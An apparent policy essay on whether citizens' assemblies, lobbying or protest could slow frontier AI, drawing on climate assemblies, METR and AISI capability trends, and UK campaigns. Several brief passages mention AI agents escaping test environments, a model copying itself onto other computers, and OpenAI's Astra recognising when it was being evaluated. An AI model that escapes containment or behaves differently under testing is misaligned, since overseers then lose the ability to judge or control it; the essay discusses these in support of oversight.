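The French convention was closer to what Extinction Rebellion wanted. President Emmanuel Macron announced it himself in April 2019, at the end of a national debate held after the yellow vests protests. He asked its 150 members how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice" (Pech and Pisani-Ferry 2020, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*). The members worked from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. They wanted a referendum on adding the fight against climate change to the constitution, which 85% of them backed, and on making the mass destruction of ecosystems, or ecocide, a crime (Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* gives the wording).

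Macron rejected three proposals and promised to pass on the other 146 "sans filtre" (without a filter). The members took this to mean that he would not reword or adapt them, according to an extract from the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat. Even on that reading, Macron promised only to pass the proposals on, not to carry them out, which is less than a binding assembly needs. Attac, a left-wing campaign group, had already complained in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) that the government was vague throughout about what it would do and that Macron meant to be the final filter.

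He did filter them. For instance, the government proposed making ecocide a lesser offence instead of a crime. The members later gave the government's response on that measure 2.7 out of 10, Natura Sciences reports. An official at the environment ministry was not surprised, and said the government had been open about such disagreements.

How much of the convention's work France enacted depends on how you count. Lage, Thema and colleagues, whose study of European assemblies comes next, cite a source for the claim that the government had implemented or was planning most of the recommendations. That test includes plans and can include weakened measures. The members instead marked each measure on how close it came to what they wanted. Macron's promise implies a third test, whether a proposal reached Parliament or the voters unchanged. The ecocide proposal passes the first test but fails the other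 two. If a government adopted two of ten proposals unchanged, weakened five and dropped three, it could report that it acted on 70%, while its critics could report that it kept its promise on 20%.

Campaigners who win such a promise should therefore get the government to define beforehand what keeping it would mean. In France the promise at least gave critics a clear standard, which the British members never had. In December 2020 the Réseau Action Climat, a French network of climate groups, called for all the proposals to go ahead unfiltered and singled out 15 as the most important for the coming climate bill (CDURABLE.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020)). The network gained a programme written by 150 non-activists.

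### Stricter than their governments

Climate assemblies have been much better at producing ambitious proposals than at getting them adopted. *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema and colleagues, 2023) collected the recommendations of ten national assemblies and one EU-wide assembly. Of 860 recommendations for reducing emissions, 332 (39%) involved "sufficiency" policies. These cut emissions by getting people to consume and produce less or change their habits, for example through a levy on frequent flyers, rather than by making technology more efficient.

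They compared the assemblies' recommendations with National Energy and Climate Plans, in which EU governments set out their policies up to 2030. In the eight countries that had both, 240 of the assemblies' 596 recommendations (40%) involved sufficiency, compared with 66 of the 812 policies in the plans (8%). The citizens were also more willing to regulate. Regulation made up 34% of the instruments in the assemblies' sufficiency policies, compared with 11% in the governments'.

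Members' average approval for the sufficiency policies was 93%, but this overstates their support because Lage and colleagues removed proposals that got less than 50% and, for Britain, ignored members who were unsure or didn't mind. For example, Climate Assembly UK's vote on a carbon tax was 53% in favour and 22% against, with the rest undecided. Ignoring the undecided members would raise approval to 53 ÷ (53 + 22), or 71%.

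The comparison with the plans has other weaknesses:

- The definition of sufficiency is broad. Better railways count if they draw people out of cars, although nobody has to give anything up.
- Every recommendation counts equally, whether it would save a little carbon or a lot.
- Governments write their plans to an EU template that has chapters on renewable energy and efficiency but none on sufficiency.
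- Assembly members do not have to win the next election or answer to an industry that loses money.

Still, the gap between 40% and 8% is large, and Lage and colleagues note that sufficiency is also rare in governments' longer-term strategies, which cover a wider range of policies. Citizens who study climate change will probably accept more restrictions than their governments propose, which weakens politicians' excuse that the public would never accept such measures. It's less certain that the wider public would agree with these citizens. Lage and colleagues cite a French survey in which respondents supported most of the convention's measures but distrusted the convention itself.

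Climate assemblies' preference for regulation may encourage AI safety advocates, most of whom want rules for AI companies rather than taxes on them. But members of climate assemblies were generally asked how to reduce emissions, so they could be expected to propose limits. The Swiss and Belgian citizens who discussed AI had no equivalent goal, and they proposed few limits on its development.

### Labour backs away

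*Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), from the British research centre CAST, reviews 25 academic publications and concludes that few national climate assemblies have had a clear effect on policy. It adds that some effects take longer to appear than people expect. It also reports that politicians generally see assemblies as a threat to their own role, although those who take part in one tend to like it more.

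The Netherlands held a national climate assembly in 2025, after the period that review covered. All 23 of its recommendations won a majority, and 13 won more than 75%. An initially sceptical activist wrote in Scientist Rebellion's *With citizens at the wheel, heading in the right direction* (2025) that they came away more hopeful. But climate assemblies, including the French convention, had never had trouble reaching large majorities.

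Britain's Labour Party retreated from the idea of citizens' assemblies in 2024, shortly before it took power. Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion, calls this a "24-hour U-turn" in *Labour's U-turn on Citizens' Assemblies Shows They Fear The People*. He thinks Labour wanted assemblies only to prop up a failing system, and dropped them once it saw that they might give ordinary people real power. He concludes that governments will only allow a "pale imitation", and that radical movements must set up assemblies themselves and use their popularity to challenge the House of Commons. Assemble's House of the People follows much the same plan.

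A more ordinary explanation is that Labour was about to win an election and had little reason to let opponents say it couldn't make up its own mind. Labour had also never officially adopted the policy, so "U-turn" may be too strong. Hallam also claims that any assembly will "back the people by definition", meaning that it will reach conclusions like his own. Climate Assembly UK is a counterexample, since only 35% of its members voted for an earlier date.

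Hallam is right that governments resist giving assemblies power, whatever their motive. Labour apparently saw a risk of losing votes by promising to consult the people, despite the toolkit's assurance to activists that no party runs that risk. Extinction Rebellion now advises its supporters to ask for a public agreement, before the assembly starts, on what the government will do with the recommendations, rather than for a "legally binding" assembly. Such an agreement is a more realistic demand and is roughly what Macron gave the French.

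### Was it a good bargain?

The demand for an assembly did win over people who would never have joined a road blockade. MPs from several parties commissioned one, and a Conservative government welcomed its report. Darren Jones, who chaired the committee that criticised the government's response, also supported a climate bill campaigners were promoting. Zero Hour's *Climate Assembly UK* used his committee's findings to argue for the bill. A demand for net zero by 2025 could not have attracted that range of support. But Parliament could accept the assembly partly because the assembly lacked the features that made the demand radical.

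The assembly process was slow, but it doesn't seem to have held up other action. The government's final refusal to reply in full came 27 months after the committees' announcement, about a third of the time Extinction Rebellion had allowed the whole country to reach net zero. During those months the group kept protesting, and ministers announced the 2030 date for cars. The delay would have mattered much more if the movement had stopped everything else to wait for the assembly.

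Disillusion is harder to measure. At the end of Climate Assembly UK, more members than before thought that the British political system worked well, but the evaluators asked them in 2020, before ministers declined to respond to their report. The French members gave their low marks after seeing what Macron had done with their proposals. If a government asked citizens to spend months on AI and then ignored them, they could end up more cynical than if it had never asked, and they might blame the campaigners who had promised that this time would be different.

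The movement's most serious loss was probably control of the question, but this also protected it. The question took the 2050 target as given, so members could not choose an earlier date or abandon net zero. No country has made a comparable legal commitment to slow frontier AI, so members of an AI assembly would have to decide whether to slow down at all.

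## Could an assembly decide the right question in time?

Frontier AI would change while an assembly was meeting, and again while ministers considered its report. Members might give a sensible answer about systems that companies had already replaced.

### Eighteen months of progress

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length has been doubling roughly every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months, or four months if one unusually strong model is included.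 AISI used the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Both estimates rely on METR's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a government takes 18 months from announcing an assembly to replying to it. If the length of tasks the best models can do doubles every four months, it would double 4.5 times in that period, growing about 23-fold. If those models could do 12-hour tasks at the announcement, as Anthropic reports of Claude Opus 4.6, they could do tasks of about 270 hours by the reply, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

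A shorter process would help a great deal. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected people that produced 23 recommendations, on subjects including AI, in three sessions over three months. The table compares this panel with slower processes, using both the four-month trend and the earlier seven-month trend.

| Process | Length | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
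|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel on democracy, 2026 | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Average assembly, first meeting to last | 17 weeks | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Assumed process, announcement to reply | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| Irish abortion law, resolution to statute | 29 months | 150 times | 18 times |

Most of the delay comes before members first meet or after they finish. Organisers could therefore save more time by recruiting members early and agreeing a deadline with the government for its reply than by cutting meetings, which would also leave members less time to think.

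The figure of 23 is only a rough guide. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could confirm a horizon of 270 hours today. AISI has only six cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, although at the current pace that equals less than six weeks of progress.

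Uncertainty about the trend matters more. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over 18 months, task length would grow about 5 times at the first rate and about 14 times at the second, so an organiser who had planned around the November estimate would soon have found it badly out of date.

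Progress could also slow. AISI writes that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success). Anthropic accepts that growth might level off but thinks this unlikely. Even if the seven-month trend returned, task length would grow sixfold during the assembly process.

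None of this means AI would become 23 times as dangerous. METR mostly uses software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. For safety advocates, a single event may matter more than the average rate of progress. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. An 18-month process that began in January 2027 would end in the middle of 2028.

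### Deciding before and judging afterwards

Some questions about AI would still have the same answer after 18 months. A person who thinks no company may gamble with other people's lives will probably not change her mind because a model can now do longer tasks. In *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026, a writer called Xiyue uses a similar distinction to divide the governance of AI into four tasks:

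1. Setting values, including how much risk society will accept.
2. Diagnosing technical incidents.
3. Choosing an emergency response.
4. Reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

Xiyue thinks assemblies are suited to setting values and to reviewing an institution's conduct. Setting values, as in Xiyue's example of the French climate convention, requires people to weigh purposes and burdens against each other. This benefits from slow discussion and does not usually require them to work out why a system failed. Reviewing conduct means comparing what the institution did with norms that people already share, which can also wait until the incident is over.

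Diagnosis needs specialists and usually has to happen fast. It may also involve dangerous information. If investigators explained to 100 people exactly how an AI agent had escaped a test environment, somebody might use the explanation to help another agent escape.

An emergency response is harder to classify, because officials must act quickly but also need public authority for what they do. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits of emergency action beforehand. Officials would then know what they were allowed to do, and the public would know that officials had to stay within agreed limits.

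U.S. Senator John Kennedy wants to require companies to put a "kill switch" in their AI models, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Someone would have to decide when to use it. Months before any emergency, an assembly could recommend who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, which services must keep running and how soon legislators must approve an extension. An official could then act within hours, and the assembly's members could meet again later to judge whether the official had stayed within those limits.

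Such rules are hard to write because nobody can foresee every emergency. If the rules required proof that a model had escaped, an official might have to wait while it spread. If they allowed a shutdown for "any serious threat", they would hardly restrain her. Limiting how long she can act would probably work better than limiting her reasons. For example, members could let her order a three-day shutdown on reasonable suspicion but require much stronger evidence for a three-month one.

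Values are also harder to separate from technical facts than the four tasks suggest. Members might decide to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, but no tester can currently show whether a model meets that standard. Nobody could conduct a retrospective review after a catastrophe with no survivors, but reviews could still be valuable after near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

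A decision to pause frontier development combines the first two tasks. Members can decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but they need current evidence from experts on how much risk the systems pose.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would deal with the shortage of time by consulting people three times, with each round slower and more thorough than the last.

The first tier is a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots. Within months, it would produce a draft setting out what a large part of humanity wants AI to do and never to do. She shows that this speed is realistic with an example from 2025, when Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its Claude models in 159 countries within a week. Organisers could publish results by region so that an average would not hide a disagreement between, say, Western and African users.

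She acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity, so their draft would have "limited legitimacy". She also says the models that summarised their answers could distort them, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries and tended to understate how much people's moral views differ. The public could not easily see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. These problems are in addition to the companies' control of the platforms.

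Her defence is that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But American women only got a nationwide right to vote in 1920, 133 years after men drafted the constitution. A consultation justified by the lack of time can't rely on corrections that slow.

In the second tier, people would deliberate with each other online, and could challenge the first draft and replace parts of it. Landemore expects this to be slower to organise but still fast enough, and it would supply human reasons that other people could assess. However, AI systems would still facilitate the discussions, and people without a good internet connection would find it hard to take part.

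The third tier consists of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feeding into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier texts. This tier would have the strongest claim to legitimacy but would take years. It would also need public money, official standing and a promise from governments to act on the results, which Landemore says only public authorities can provide. Preparations are at an early stage, and in September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI was still working with others to design its community assemblies.

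The tiers give people something to use if time runs out, which is an advantage over waiting for a perfect assembly. But they also give a government an excuse to stop early. A minister who disliked national assemblies could point to the chatbot consultation and say the public had already been heard.

Drafting the text quickly would not make it take effect quickly either. Landemore compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which gained weight "over decades". She suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies, but governments would first have to agree on those penalties. Her opening questions are about what people want from AI, what should be off limits and who should govern it. The answers would probably include little about how fast companies should build the next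 models.

### Three questions to compare

An advocate who wants an assembly to consider the pace of frontier AI could propose a broad question, a conditional one or a direct one. The wording below is illustrative.

| Question | How soon the answer would date | What a government could do with it | Could critics call it loaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad:** "How should AI develop in our society?" | Slowly for values, faster for specific proposals | Add parts of it to a strategy | Hardly |
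| **Conditional:** "What evidence, if any, should trigger a pause, what should end it, and who should decide?" | Slowly, unless it depends on a particular test | Write it into law, licences or an international agreement | Yes, from both sides |
| **Direct:** "Should the government pause frontier AI development now?" | Within months | Pause work at home, or seek a joint pause | Yes, if it offers no alternative or leaves "pause" undefined |

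The broad question is the easiest to defend, but it is the least useful to someone who wants a slowdown. The EU panel covered AI along with social media, media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. The European Commission said only that the panel's recommendations would inform its work.

The conditional question gives members a more definite job. Anthropic writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and companies have not agreed on the trigger. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they have no common benchmark. An assembly could decide which dangers should count, such as a model that can copy itself onto other companies' computers. It could not design the benchmark itself, but it could leave the testing to AISI.

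Members would have to avoid tying their trigger to one measurement. If they had chosen a METR time horizon of 20 hours, METR could not currently tell them reliably whether a model had passed it. Better tests may not solve this, because models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that testers were evaluating it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI still released it.

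This suggests asking members whether the company should have to wait if the testers cannot tell, which they could answer without technical training. The answer depends on who should bear the risk of a mistake, so it would not become outdated with each new model. It would also be more useful to a regulator than a list of dangerous capabilities, because the regulator would know what to do with an inconclusive result.

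Both companies and safety advocates could object to the conditional question. A company could say that the question assumes some evidence would justify a pause, much as the embryo-editing jurors complained about the words "any circumstances". Adding "if any" partly answers this objection. Safety advocates could say that the question assumes companies may keep building until somebody finds evidence of danger, when companies ought to prove safety first. Members should be free to reject both assumptions.

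The direct question would give a minister the clearest answer, but its terms would take a lot of work to define. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that supporters of a slower pace have not said whether they mean an extra week of safety testing, six months between major models or something more drastic. Members would need to know which systems a pause covered, how long it lasted and whether other countries had to join.

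Even a clear yes might be hard to carry out, because nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked Washington to help develop them. A government could use the verdict to justify funding that work and to seek treaty partners. It could also stop large training runs in its own territory, though in Britain that would have little effect on the pace of AI development worldwide.

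Opponents would examine the wording of the question too. If an assembly could choose only between a pause and no pause, they could reasonably object that the organisers had left out mandatory standards, which many people prefer to a ban.

A vote against a pause would also carry a risk for advocates. Members might reject a pause because the systems they heard about seemed manageable. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every four months, companies could cite that vote a year later to defend systems that could do tasks eight times as long. The conditional question largely avoids this risk, because members who reject a pause today can also say what would change their minds.

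An assembly could therefore start with the conditional question and leave the direct one until its last weekend, when members would vote on whether any existing system already met their trigger. They would then have the most recent evidence possible and would have chosen the standard before applying it. AISI could then check new models against the same standard, and the government could recall the members if AISI could not reach a conclusion.

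## How does deliberation compare with lobbying and protest?

An assembly needs somebody in power to call it and respond to its report. Campaigners who doubt that anyone will do so could instead spend their time lobbying legislators or organising marches, as several British groups already do. Each activity rests on a theory of change, an account of how it is supposed to produce the result its backers want. The table lists the steps in each theory, with the step most likely to fail in bold.

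| Method | Steps from activity to policy |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | Meet legislators → convince some of them of the danger → get a bill introduced → **win over the government or a majority, against richer opponents** → law |
| Protest | Recruit marchers → **grow large enough to hold attention** → convince politicians that votes depend on the issue → ministers act |
| Deliberation | **Find somebody in power who will commission an assembly and respond to it** → members hear the case for restraint → they endorse it → the public takes notice → ministers act |

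Every step has to work. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is only 17%.

### Briefings, bills and vetoes

ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, had briefed more than 70 British legislators by May 2025, by its own count. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around human authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that might help someone build such a system.

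Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This is impressive access for a small non-profit, which also kept almost complete control of the message, because the bill deals with loss of human control and does not cover copyright or data centres.

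The government refused to back Sobel's bill. Stan notes that Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule. This procedure gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill, but not the majority needed to pass it. Such bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November. Ministers also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes how the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed it as an amendment to a cyber security bill.

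The letter's signatories had more success with their other request, that Burnham use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. He has since made control of AI the main goal of that presidency. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The letter may have helped, but Burnham cited the AI Security Institute's advice, and the summer's hacking incidents would have worried him without any lobbying. He has promised human control of AI, which falls far short of a ban.

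California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the bill never became law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue over severe harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 built on the campaign for SB 1047, but it left out the shutdown requirement.

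Federal bills go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop companies from training any system above a set amount of computing power until a new department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House and Senate versions both went to committee in September. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders, who introduced the Senate version, plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. It would then face the presidential veto, which makes any strong AI law difficult to pass.

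Industry money is another obstacle. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early contributions are not totals for the 2026 elections, but they give an idea of the imbalance.

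Money didn't decide every result in November. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that most Americans who voted on local data-centre measures opposed the data centres, and attributes the backlash to electricity bills and noise as well as to AI. The Democrats' victory is weaker evidence about the power of AI money, because Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties.

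### From two protesters to hundreds

PauseAI UK began in 2023 with a two-person protest, its director Joseph Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. By its own account, the group now costs about £100,000 a year to run. Its attendance has doubled about every seven months, which the group calls "(very) roughly" exponential growth.

The group imagines two ways of winning. In the first, 10,000 dedicated volunteers act as a special interest, like the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once telephoned a politician all day for five weeks. Twenty volunteers in each constituency would ask their MP for meetings. In the second, protests keep doubling until an AI accident frightens the country, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause.

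The march on 21 November 2026 tested the growth claim. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds" of marchers. A correspondent for TASS, the Russian state news agency, counted about 1,000, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*. If attendance had doubled every seven months from February's 300, about 700 people would have marched, which fits either report. PauseAI UK had hoped for at least 600.

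The growth may have been faster than that comparison suggests. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers for their joint February march, so PauseAI's own share was about 150. If 700 people came to PauseAI's November march, its following had more than quadrupled in nine months.

Even so, going from 700 marchers to a million would take about ten and a half doublings, or six years at the claimed rate, so the plan depends on an accident speeding up growth. Something like that happened in September. After the hacking incidents and the warnings of extinction, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. But marching takes much more time than signing up, and two months later at most 1,000 people marched. If 20,000 people had signed up, fewer than 5% of them marched, because some of the marchers must have been supporters already.

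Marches in other cities have drawn similar numbers. The novelist Robin Sloan estimated that a July march in San Francisco drew people in the "low hundreds". The setting can also limit the audience. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained that marchers passed company offices on a Saturday, when the offices were closed and nobody was about. News coverage can make up for this, and national newspapers did report on the February march.

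PauseAI UK's best claim to have influenced a company rests on an open letter, signed by 63 politicians in August 2025, that criticised Google DeepMind for not letting the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK calls this notable but does not say that the letter caused it. Google may have planned to provide access anyway, and TIME had also publicised the lapse. Protest and lobbying overlap in PauseAI UK's work, since it also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches.

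There seems to be no published study of whether AI protests change public opinion. The most relevant finding comes from Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. Transformer reports that the group found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. PauseAI UK doesn't think it is especially good at persuading the public. It expects AI itself to alarm people and tries to turn their alarm into organised pressure. Since about two thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast, this is probably a better use of a small budget than persuasion, at least if British opinion is similar.

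### Marching with people who have other worries

Miller has noticed that most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad coalition until they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. Before the joint march, he defended the alliance with Pull the Plug, whose organisers he found sincere and easy to work with. PauseAI UK also kept a separate sign-up page and its own demands about frontier development to keep the two groups' messages distinct.

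The objection is that a pause is a radical policy, and radical policies need supporters who understand the specific risk. A pause would stop companies from building systems that have not yet hurt anybody. Someone who marched because of water use or stolen illustrations has no particular reason to insist on a pause, and might be satisfied if the government offered cleaner data centres and stronger copyright. One musician at the February march told Transformer that he wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. Under such a scheme, a company could still train the world's most powerful model as long as it used the model legitimately.

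Some people on the other side dislike the alliance just as much. The blogger sayyesdono called it "the worst possible popular front", because talk of extinction has little to do with how people experience AI in daily life.

Both complaints have some merit, but joint marches seem worth holding because a newspaper or a minister will notice one crowd of 300 more than two of 150. The larger crowd helps much less in negotiations, when each group has to decide which concessions are enough. Keeping separate demands, as Miller did, at least lets PauseAI UK reject an offer that Pull the Plug accepts.

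PauseAI UK's and Pull the Plug's autumn marches were two weeks apart. The three PauseAI UK marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* all talked about extinction. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to a December march about surveillance, misinformation and the environment, and offered them places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. PauseAI UK wants to stay strictly non-partisan and to attract people who don't usually protest, some of whom would feel out of place in those blocs. Separate marches may suit both groups better, but they could also be a sign that the coalition is weakening.

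A demand for a citizens' assembly is unusually good at holding together a coalition of safety advocates and campaigners against present harms, because coalition members don't have to agree on what the assembly should decide. This only postpones the argument until somebody has to write the assembly's question. Campaigners against present harms would probably want a broad question, while safety advocates would want one about the pace of frontier AI.

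### Finding a commissioner

Transformer observes that earlier movements on climate and economics often demanded assemblies, but that assemblies have rarely made much headway. Safety advocates would need a commissioner who cares about the danger and has some power over policy.

Burnham may care enough, judging by his public warnings. But so far he has chosen diplomacy and official standards, and nothing suggests that he wants an assembly.

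Parliamentary committees are a more promising route, since six of them commissioned Climate Assembly UK without needing ministers to run it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has already called for a new AI bill. Darren Jones, who chaired the committee that criticised ministers for not answering Climate Assembly UK in full, has written to the prime minister about the "unsafe development of super intelligence". He knows what can go wrong after an assembly reports, and the legislators who signed ControlAI's letter would be obvious recruits. They would find it easier to get a committee to hold an assembly than to pass Sobel's bill against the government's wishes, though a committee can't promise that ministers will respond.

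### Costs and risks compared

| | Lobbying | Protest | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Specialist staff over several years; opponents can spend far more | About £100,000 a year for PauseAI UK | About £80,000 for a short campaign-run assembly and £760,000 for an average one; a public commissioner may pay |
| Time to effect | Months to get a bill introduced, often years to get a law | Unpredictable, with sudden growth after an accident | About four months of meetings, but perhaps 18 months from announcement to reply |
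| Control over the message | High in a draft bill, lower once legislators amend it | High in a single-issue march, lower in a coalition | Low, because members reach their own conclusions |
| Exposure to an adverse result | A refusal or veto, which campaigners can try to reverse | A small turnout that makes the cause look weak | A public verdict against restraint, which opponents can quote |
| What remains if it fails | A draft law and legislators who know the subject | Volunteers and a contact list | Published evidence and reasons, possibly including reasons not to pause |

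The main difference is that failure at an assembly can do more damage to the cause. If an assembly hears the case for a pause and rejects it, companies can say that informed citizens disagree with safety advocates. ControlAI's lobbying and PauseAI UK's protests carry no comparable risk, because legislators' refusal to support a ban doesn't show what the public thinks, and low turnout at a protest may only be due to bad weather.

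Deliberation can also win supporters who are harder to dismiss, because they had no settled view on AI before a lottery chose them. Opponents can dismiss ControlAI's allies in Parliament as people a lobby group has persuaded, and marchers as people who already agreed.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety group has £100,000 and wants to raise the chance that the government adopts a binding limit on frontier AI. Spending the money on lobbying would raise that chance by 1 percentage point. The group could instead support an advisory assembly that a public body will definitely hold and pay for.

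An endorsement of restraint has a 30% chance of moving ministers to act, and if they do, the chance of a binding limit rises by 20 points. An endorsement therefore raises that chance by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points on average. If assembly members ignore restraint, ministers can take this as a sign that the public isn't worried, which lowers the chance of a limit by 1 point. If members consider restraint and reject it, the chance falls by 4 points.

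| What the assembly does | Probability | Effect on the chance of a limit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses restraint | 45% | +6 points | +2.70 |
| Ignores it | 40% | −1 point | −0.40 |
| Rejects it | 15% | −4 points | −0.60 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **+1.70** |

The assembly is worth 1.7 points, more than lobbying. It would still be worth more if the chance of rejection doubled to 30% and the chance of being ignored fell to 25%, because the total would then be 2.70 − 0.25 − 1.20 = 1.25 points.

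Lobbying becomes the better choice if ministers are half as likely to act on an endorsement. At a 15% chance, an endorsement is worth only 3 points and the assembly 1.35 − 0.40 − 0.60 = 0.35 points. The two options are equal at about 22%. The calculation also depends on the assembly being commissioned. If the group first has to campaign for it and has a 50% chance of success, the assembly's original 1.7 points fall to 0.85, and lobbying is again better.

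Lobbying would also be the better choice if the chance of endorsement fell from 45% to below 36%, with the other two outcomes keeping their relative odds. The Swiss and Belgian assemblies suggest that a broad question could easily lower the chance that far. Advocates can argue for a narrower question, but they have much less control over whether ministers will listen, so they should try to get a public promise of a reasoned reply before spending much on an assembly.

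The example leaves out the possibility that one activity makes another more effective. An endorsement would be more useful to a group that already had friendly MPs and a bill ready to introduce.

### Using all three

The obvious way to combine the three is to protest until a government or committee commissions an assembly, then use the assembly's mandate to lobby for its recommendations to become law. Extinction Rebellion's protests helped to get an assembly commissioned, but ministers never had to answer its report properly. Irish campaigners kept up the pressure after their assembly voted.

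Protest may be more useful after an assembly than before one. Friendly MPs could ask a committee to commission an assembly without any protest. Once its report was out, ministers would be tempted to ignore it, and protesters could then make the simple and popular demand that they reply to a hundred ordinary citizens. Lobbyists could meanwhile bring MPs a bill based on the assembly's recommendations, which would be harder to dismiss than one ControlAI had written alone.

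The deadline for this plan is the G20 summit in November 2027. If organisers recruited members by the spring and held meetings for 17 weeks, the average for an assembly, Burnham could have the report before the final negotiations. An 18-month process that began in January 2027 would finish too late.

The methods also interfere with each other. Ministers could tell supporters of Sobel's bill to wait for the assembly, which would delay the quicker route. Lobbyists would do better to keep pressing for measures that don't depend on the assembly's result, such as early testing by the AI Security Institute.

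Protesters would have to change their tactics while the assembly met. PauseAI UK always aims to hold the biggest protest it can, but a large crowd outside the venue could look like intimidation and give opponents a reason to reject the result. The group could march before the first meeting and after the report, and stay away in between.

The groups also disagree about what would count as success. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that simply slowing the path to superintelligence would not address the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide prohibition would. PauseAI UK wants a global pause until an international agency decides that more powerful systems are safe. An assembly might recommend something weaker than either, such as six more months of testing between major models. ControlAI would probably lobby against treating that as enough,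 while other advocates would accept it as a first step. A minister who wanted to do very little could cite their disagreement as a reason.

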